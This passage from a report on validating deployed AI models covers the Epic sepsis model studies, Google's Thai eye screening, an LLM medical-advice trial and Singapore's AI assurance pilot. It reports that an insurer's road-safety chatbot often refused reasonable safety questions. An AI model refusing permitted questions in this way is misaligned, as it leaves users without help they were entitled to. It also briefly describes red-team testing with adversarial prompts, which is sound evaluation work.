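Other industries state the conditions for using a product more precisely. In automated driving, the *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. When Mercedes-Benz introduced its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, drivers could use it only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h. The car itself can check its speed and position, and hand control back to the driver when a condition no longer holds.

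The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the same idea in its guidance on machine learning. It asks developers to define the range and distribution of each input for which they can support claims about a system's performance, and to monitor inputs in operation. This is close to the detector the insurer wants, which would compare inputs with the tested distribution itself.

Medical devices have *indications for use*, which specify the condition a device addresses and the patients it is for. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Its indications covered adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with that disease, and specified the camera to use. A clinic can check each patient and its camera against that description.

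Such limits are easier to write for a narrow product than for a general language model. Nobody can list every kind of message the model might receive, and the differences that matter may be in meaning, which a sensor can't measure. A system can also fail within its written limits, for example if a car meets a strange obstacle on an approved road.

The insurer can still test its own narrow use and then write limits for it. It might allow a fixed version of the model to sort English or Swahili messages of up to 200 words about crops or livestock, under the current claims rules. Software can check the language, length and model version for every request, and staff can check the rules whenever they change.

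### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act requires somewhat similar statements for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the provider must also describe how well the system works for particular groups and what input data it needs.

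Article 26 requires deployers to follow these instructions, monitor the system and, if they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Deployers can hardly ensure this without knowing what the provider tested, so the two articles depend on each other.

Sorting farm claims isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles probably wouldn't help the insurer. The articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring. A company with a high-risk system would need to check whether the delay is in force, and what date now applies, before relying on either article.

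Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build systems on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. The insurer is probably one of these companies. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before it took effect. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

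An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of its inputs, and, where applicable, information about the data used for training, testing and validation. The list does not include test results for each language or task. Developers of models with systemic risk must document their evaluation results in detail for regulators rather than customers.

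Article 53 does give the insurer a basis for asking which version the developer tested, whether the tests included Swahili messages written by native speakers, and which settings the testers used. If the developer can't point to a test that included such messages, the insurer should treat claims written in Swahili as untested and have a clerk check them until it has labelled enough of them to measure the model's accuracy.

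## How deployed models have fared at new sites, and how often sites check

Few deployers publish what happens after they put a model to use. Hospitals are the main exception, because they record each patient's outcome and can compare it with the model's prediction. *External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a place or period not used in its development. *Local validation* is external validation that a deployer does on its own cases. Most of the models in the hospital studies are much simpler than language models and predict a single event from a patient's record. But like the insurer, the hospitals had bought a model from a company that had tested it on other people's cases.

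### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading seller of electronic health records, released a model that uses a patient's record to estimate their risk of sepsis. The model updates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported in its documentation an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

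In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases, missing 1,709. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases.

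About one alert in eight was correct, and many of the correct alerts came too late to help. Of the 6,971 stays with an alert, 183 (one in 38) involved a patient with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic replied that the hospital had not tuned the model first and had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

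### What the hospital could have known

The gap came largely from how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

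*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing matters, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
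| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a test or antibiotics, the order goes into the patient's record and can raise the model's risk score. This is called *label leakage*. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues left out predictions made after the first order, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop may be because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay.

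All three rows describe the same model in the same hospital. An AUROC of 0.87 would accurately measure how well the model lists sepsis cases after the event, but would be useless to a nurse who wants a warning.

Comparing old and new inputs would probably not have revealed this, because Michigan's records could have looked like those of any other hospital. The model's documentation was more promising, since Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula, inputs, accuracy figures and information about training. A hospital that noticed antibiotics among the inputs could have decided to test how well the model worked before anyone had ordered them, though it would not have known the result in advance.

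Before showing nurses any alerts, the hospital could also have had the model score patients for a few months and compared the scores with what happened to those patients.

### Variation between hospitals

Validating a model at one hospital doesn't show how well it will work at others, even in the same network. A later study tested the first version of the sepsis model in nine networked hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

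A hospital knows these things about its patients before it buys a model, so they could serve as a warning, though only a rough one. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the separate results for the nine hospitals. The two with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and the two with the lowest, 4% to 5%, both had 0.72. Among the hospitals in between, a higher sepsis rate did not always go with a lower AUROC. One hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with 6.5% had 0.60.

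*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments. Its median warning time was zero minutes, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

Hospitals can also notice some changes after deployment without waiting for outcomes. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose sharply across 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan said the number of alerts felt untenable. Alerts are easy to count, and a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate, but the count alone can't show whether patients had become sicker or the model had become less accurate.

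### The updated model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, a different type built from decision trees that each customer can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays in four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

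| Health system | AUROC | Stays with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time, the new version matched or beat Epic's reported range at three of the four sites and fell barely below it at Michigan. The old version, run silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six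 false alerts for every true one.

Most alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. The share of alerts that are right, called the *positive predictive value* (PPV), depends on how common the condition is:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{rate})}.$$

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of non-sepsis cases that don't. MetroHealth had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 96% and a sepsis rate of 1.8%, which gives a PPV of about 20%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Oregon's rate of 6.4%, about half of the alerts would have been correct. This is why MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon or Emory.

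Any hospital that knows its sepsis rate can do this calculation before buying the model. The result is a rough estimate, because sensitivity and specificity also vary between sites.

The last column of the table shows another limit that was visible in advance. Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria by then without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. If those patients count as missed, the threshold that was supposed to catch 60% of Michigan's cases caught about 42%. Without running the model, a hospital could have checked how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts.

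Thresholds don't transfer between sites either. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases that had scores.

The model did better at health systems where a larger share of sepsis patients already had it when they arrived at the emergency department. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, and at MetroHealth 60% did, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. This agrees with earlier findings that sepsis is harder to predict in patients who develop it during a hospital stay. But four health systems are too few to tell whether this explains the gap or whether differences in patients, laboratories and record-keeping do.

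The improvement can't be credited to local fine-tuning, because no site ran the new version without it. The live alerts may also have inflated the results, since an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

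According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan results.

### Which of Epic's other models held up

Patel and colleagues collected 22 external validations of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with Epic's own figures. All the sepsis results are for the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

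| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies | Range across sites and patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |
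| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) | – |

The models for deterioration and for death in intensive care came close to Epic's figures. The models for sepsis, end-of-life care and missed appointments fell well short, though only two studies had tested the last of these. Averages like these are of limited help to a hospital deciding whether to use a model. For each model with more than one study, Patel and colleagues attributed at least 93% of the variation in results to real differences between studies rather than chance.

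The individual results also show that an obvious change in the inputs is a poor predictor of failure. Epic presumably trained the deterioration model on records that included no COVID-19 patients, yet at Michigan the AUROC was 0.80 both for them and for other patients. In a separate study of 500 COVID-19 patients, the AUROC was only 0.63.

The readmission model was tested at a hospital in Switzerland, with a different population and health system, and had an AUROC of 0.69, close to the overall average. At three Duke University hospitals in North Carolina, it had 0.72 to 0.76. But among 467 Duke patients who went home on intravenous antibiotics or similar treatment, it had 0.51, no better than guessing. Someone comparing sites would have worried about Switzerland rather than this small group at Duke, where the model otherwise worked.

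The insurer could make the same mistake by worrying about a new region and overlooking a small group of unusual policies held by existing customers.

Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results, so the true averages could be lower than the published ones. The true averages could also be higher, because a paper is more interesting when it shows that a widely used model fails than when it shows that the model performs as claimed.

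### A model with its own input check

Google's system for Thai eye clinics came with a check that rejects unsuitable inputs. Most deployers have to build such a check themselves. The system examines photographs of patients' eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. If a photograph isn't clear enough, the system marks it ungradable and gives no diagnosis.

Google had good reason to expect success, because it had already validated the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, so the patients were familiar. But all of those images were gradable, so the validation measured only how well the system read clear photographs, not how many of them a busy clinic would produce.

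Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Nurses often took the photographs in poor light, sometimes for dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses spent time retaking and editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease. Slow internet caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

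The check kept the system from making predictions from blurred images, but patients whose images were rejected then needed to see a specialist. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and it aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year. If the system had rejected images from a fifth of the patients in such a programme, 540,000 people a year would have needed a specialist for that reason alone, or 2,700 per specialist.

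During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient (Beede 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip but took more of the specialists' time.

A later trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked its work. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including signs of disease and ungradable images. The system therefore remained accurate in real clinics, and the main problems came from images it could not grade.

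The rejection rate would have been easy to measure in advance. Nurses could have taken 50 photographs in each clinic on an ordinary day and counted the rejections, which requires no diagnoses. The insurer could similarly run its gate on a month of messages before deployment. If the gate would send 300 claims a week to a clerk who can handle 100, the insurer needs a different threshold or more clerks.

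### When the way of use is untested

In the Thai clinics, the system could at least detect a problem with a photograph, but a chatbot may have no sign that a person has left out an important symptom.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each participant imagined being the patient, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, typically an internet search.

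When given the full scenarios directly, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

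The loss happened in two stages. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, 26 points less than when they had the whole scenario. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more later. The rate fell at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

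The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Two common substitutes for testing with real people did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real users, which is a serious concern for audits that rely on simulated users.

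An input detector would probably not have helped either. The messages were ordinary health questions, and developers test their models heavily on health. A detector with only complete scenarios as its reference set would probably have flagged nearly all the messages, including those that led to good advice.

A deployer could have told from the descriptions of the tests that nobody had tested the intended use. An exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, and the person marking the answer doesn't have to act on it. The intended use differed in both respects. A pilot with 30 people would then have been enough to reveal the problem, because only about ten of them would have named a relevant condition, while the models' own results suggested that about 28 would.

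Bean and colleagues collected the data in 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may produce better questions and clearer explanations, though the researchers were unsure whether higher test scores would lead to better results with real users. The participants were also describing imagined symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe theirs differently.

The insurer should test the model with farmers' messages exactly as they arrived. If its staff write neat sample claims that mention the animal, the date and the cause of loss, the model may sort nearly all of them correctly, but farmers leave such details out. If a clerk makes the final decision after reading the model's suggestion, the insurer should measure the clerk's decisions too.

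### How many hospitals check

In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology, 65% of the 2,425 US hospitals in the sample used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning different error rates for different groups of patients.

Federal figures from the next survey show that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. Of these, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had tested for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Much of the apparent rise from 2023, when the figures were 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, comes from a difference in counting. The 2023 figures seem to include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Counted that way, testing for accuracy rose from about 63% to 71% in the federal figures,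 and testing for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

The breakdown by type of hospital also appears to use the stricter count.

| Hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Evaluated after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
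| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Customers of the leading records company | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other records companies | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are much less likely to check their predictive models than hospitals in multi-hospital systems, and the gap is growing. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems and fell from 44% to 41% in independent hospitals. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive models at all (37% compared with 86%).

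The survey included no question about why hospitals skip these tests, but cost and staffing are likely reasons. Health systems need to employ data scientists who can evaluate the models they buy, according to an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study. A large system can spread the cost of employing them over many hospitals.

Small hospitals also have fewer cases. Epic recommends that customers fine-tune the new sepsis model on at least 35,000 visits or stays, which would take seven years to collect at a hospital with 5,000 a year. Testing requires less data, but if 2% of the hospital's 5,000 visits or stays involve sepsis, a year of data includes only 100 cases, enough to estimate the share the model catches to within about 10 percentage points.

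Most of these hospitals use at least some models that they didn't build. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from the company that supplied their electronic records. Half also used models they had built themselves.

### What surveys and published validations leave out

Hospitals reported in the survey whether they had tested a model, but the question didn't cover how many patients the test included, what the hospital found or whether it acted on the result. A hospital that measured an AUROC of 0.63 and kept the model would count as having tested it.

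Because the question covers data from "your hospital or health system", a hospital could also answer yes if only a larger one in the same system had run a test. Such answers may account for some of the high figures for multi-hospital systems. In the nine networked hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a good result at one hospital does not rule out a poor one at another.

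One person usually answers for the whole hospital and doesn't always know whether its models were tested. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy tests and 21% about tests for bias. At most about 3% said they had tested none of their models for accuracy. About half of the invited hospitals didn't respond. The federal figures adjust for differences such as size and location, but this can't correct for any hospitals that didn't respond because they had done no testing.

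Published validations have a similar gap. The 22 studies that Patel and colleagues collected cover 34 sites, while hundreds of hospitals use the models. University of Michigan researchers took part in at least five of the studies. The sites that publish are mostly large teaching hospitals with research staff, so there is little evidence about independent hospitals, which are also the least likely to test a model themselves. These sources don't show whether the models do better or worse there.

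Even a careful validation can count only the failures that appear in its records. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counts as a patient without it. If the model gave that patient a low score, the study counted the prediction as correct. The study also wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

The insurer has the same blind spot, and it is worse for false claims that the model sends to "pay now" than for valid claims that it delays. A farmer will probably complain about a delay but will not complain about being paid for a false claim, and the insurer's records will show a quick, successful payment. To find those wrongly paid claims, the insurer has to send an assessor to a random sample of the claims it would otherwise have paid without a visit.

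## Reports from domain-specific testing by deployers and third parties

A chatbot's answer, unlike a hospital's prediction, usually has no later outcome to check it against, so someone has to collect test questions and judge the replies. A deployer can do this itself or hire a specialist firm. Either can test the whole application, including the deployer's instructions, documents and filters, rather than the model alone.

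### Singapore's pilot

In early 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed a language-model application with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the applications came from ten industries. All but one were already in use, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders.

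Each pair had to decide which risks mattered, how to measure them, what inputs to use, and who or what would judge the outputs. The most common concern was inaccurate or incomplete answers. Public benchmarks were little help in measuring this because they don't contain the right answers to questions about a company's internal documents. Only five tests used them, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. Ten tests simulated unusual situations, nine used data made for the particular application, and seven used *red-teaming*, deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

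Most tests used both human reviewers and a language model as judge. One method was used in 13 tests and the other in 14, but which was which differs between the report's text and its table.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Five had trouble accessing the application through its API, five had problems with confidentiality, and four had trouble getting enough of the experts' time. In three cases, the results were hard to repeat because the application gave different answers to the same input. Most tests used a few hundred cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

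The organisers did not ask to see the results, and the case studies describe methods and problems but give no accuracy scores. The pilot is therefore good evidence about how to test an application, but not about how often such applications fail.

### An insurer's road-safety chatbot

One of the applications belonged to a multinational insurer. It was a public chatbot that gave advice on safe driving, based mainly on a document of about 200 pages. The tester, Verify AI, could only send messages and read replies. It didn't know which model the chatbot used, what instructions the insurer had given it, or how the filters worked. The AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes three sets of tests:

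1. Verify AI divided the document into passages and had a language model write questions about them. It sent the chatbot 10,000 ordinary questions. A language model judged whether the answers matched the document, and simple text matching checked the citations.
2. It sent 100,000 questions about driving that the document might not cover. These came from other documents, language models and the testers themselves.
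3. It sent 50,000 prompts designed to make the chatbot misbehave.

The case study calls the second set out-of-distribution. The deployer can check this label because it has the document and can look up whether a question falls outside it. Deployers can rarely make the same check against the developer's tests.

The chatbot frequently made up facts. Verify AI found these errors hard to confirm because it couldn't see which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The chatbot also often refused to answer reasonable safety questions, and many of the answers that lowered its accuracy score were refusals rather than false statements. Refusals and fabrications need different fixes and have different consequences for a driver, but the case study doesn't give a rate for either.

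The work took about 46 hours of staff time and less than £1,000 in model fees. With 100,000 questions, the margin of error at 90% accuracy would be about 0.2 percentage points, but this applies only to the kinds of questions that Verify AI generated. A few hundred real messages would be better evidence of the chatbot's accuracy in use.

### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, used a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. The model extracted eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and followed a US guideline to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a ready-made measure of summary quality. Such measures may give every fact the same weight, even though a wrong polyp count can make an otherwise good summary useless.

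The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, the hospital's tester, replaced the single score with separate checks that didn't need a language model as judge. Experts had recorded the right facts and recommendation for about 100 past reports. One check compared the model's facts with the experts', and another compared the recommendations. SoftServe also wrote the guideline as a computer program to check whether the model's recommendation followed from the facts the model had extracted.

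Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because different findings can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendation alone would count such a case as a success. Under distribution shift, the same mistake could produce wrong advice for a patient with a different combination of findings.

The program left out some unusual cases. The work took about 30 hours. The hospital and SoftServe concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of the documents, and they struggled to get experts to label more each time they improved the system.

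The same approach would suit farm claims. The insurer could have the model extract the animal, the number lost, the cause and the date, and then apply the claims rules with ordinary software. If the rule on small livestock changed, the insurer would edit the software, and its tests of the model's extraction would still be valid.

### Finance, travel and law

Tookitaki sells software that helps banks investigate possible money laundering. Its tester, Resaro, checked 400 written case summaries and 300 questions to the software's chatbot. A quarter of the summaries were in Mandarin, and another quarter used data with deliberate faults, such as misspelled names or negative ages. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) reports that Resaro had to create the cases because Tookitaki had no real client data available for testing. A bank that buys the software is still outside the tested conditions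 in one important respect, because the test did not include its own customers or transactions.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes two tests of Changi Airport's chatbot. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and looked for made-up facts, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 adversarial prompts and measured how many steps it took to get a harmful reply. There is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough for a public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the results by its own expectations.

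In a separate exercise with IMDA, Resaro tested a search assistant on Singapore Airlines' website. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how Resaro divided each answer into individual claims. *Precision* was the share of the assistant's claims that the reference answer supported, and *recall* was the share of the reference answer's claims that the assistant included. For example, if the reference answer contained two claims, that a passport must be valid for six months and that a visa is required, an answer with only the passport claim would have 100% precision and 50% recall.

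| Application | Test cases | Where the cases came from | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's road-safety chatbot | 160,000 messages | Mostly generated by software | About 46 hours |
| Hospital report summaries | About 100 reports | Past patients, with experts' labels | About 30 hours |
| Money-laundering assistant | 400 summaries and 300 questions | Created for the test | About 150 hours |
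| Airport chatbot, misuse | About 27,000 prompts | Generated during the test | About 100 hours, plus a week of a developer's time |
| Airport chatbot, ordinary use | About 100 conversations per topic | Generated from the airport's information | Not published |
| Airline search assistant | 2,800 questions | Two-thirds synthetic, one-third altered versions of staff questions | Not published |

The hospital's test was the smallest, but it was the only one built entirely on real cases. The test sizes in the second column don't measure how relevant each test is to the people who will use the application.

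Singapore continued the programme as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. That total appears to include the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13. IMDA also used lessons from the pilot in a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

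One of the 2026 tests covered LawNet AI, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro again ran the test and found that general-purpose methods for creating test data did not suit law, where a later decision can replace an older one and a small change in how someone asks a question can change the right answer. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* warns that a test that ignores these features will miss failures a legal expert would notice immediately. The insurer would have the same problem if a language model wrote its test claims without knowing which policy clauses were current.

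These tests cover law, medicine and finance, but each concerns one application with its own documents and instructions. Another law firm or bank can copy the method but can't assume that its own application would perform as well, even if it uses the same model.

### Tests in several languages

The pilot also covered a manufacturing company's staff assistant that worked in English and Chinese. Safeguards that worked in English could fail in Chinese, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025).

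Government AI institutes have jointly tested the same problem. One exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages to test safeguards against harms such as privacy violations and violent crime. Singapore's institute tested all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated some tests to see whether the computing setup affected the results. People checked the language models' judgements in each language.

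UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in a later joint test of AI agents, safeguards were slightly stronger in English, where the pass rate was about 40%. That low pass rate probably matters more to a deployer than the small gap between languages. However, the dataset was small, and these exercises tested safety rather than accuracy at ordinary work, so they wouldn't show the insurer whether a model can sort a Swahili claim.

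A sandbox test of a Thai bank group's staff assistant is closer to what the insurer needs. The assistant answers questions about insurance and benefits. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, its supported inputs include Thai, English, a mix of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Farmers who mix Swahili with English present a similar difficulty.

### Who pays the tester and who sees the results

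Outside testers typically work under contract, as Partnership on AI's *Closing the assurance divide* (2026) describes. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) describes a sandbox in which deployers choose their tester and negotiate the terms. Testers may charge, particularly if they have already done a free test, and the organisers were working towards paying part of the fee. The results remain confidential to the deployer and the tester, and participants publish only limited details about how they tested.

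This arrangement works reasonably well for a deployer that wants to find its own problems. It is less reassuring when a software company pays for the test and uses it to sell the product, because a tester that wants more work has a reason to be lenient and the company can keep a bad result private. At least five of the pilot's applications were meant for other businesses to use. An insurer considering such a product should ask for the scores, the test cases and the version tested, and then test the product on its own insurance claims.

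In AI Airlock, a programme for medical AI run by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, the companies carried out all the tests and analyses themselves. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* makes their reports public, so readers can examine the methods and conclusions, but they have to allow for the companies' interest in a good result. Singapore's programme, by contrast, uses outside testers but keeps the results private.

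Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has also accredited its first testing firms. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers technical competence, finances and readiness to do the work. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that "deployment differences" and later changes to a system fall outside its scope. Accreditation can help the insurer choose a competent tester, but the insurer still has to make sure the test matches its use.

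A few deployers publish some of their own results. Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using official guidance, and tested it with more than 10,000 people in two pilots. The agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. In the pilots, some users received no answer because they worded their questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, so the team gave the chatbot the ability to ask for clarification.

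The chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. A deployer comparing published scores should check whether refusals count as errors.

### What a small labelled test can show

For a random sample of $n$ cases with measured accuracy $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

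$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy, 100 test cases give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points and 400 give about 3, since halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

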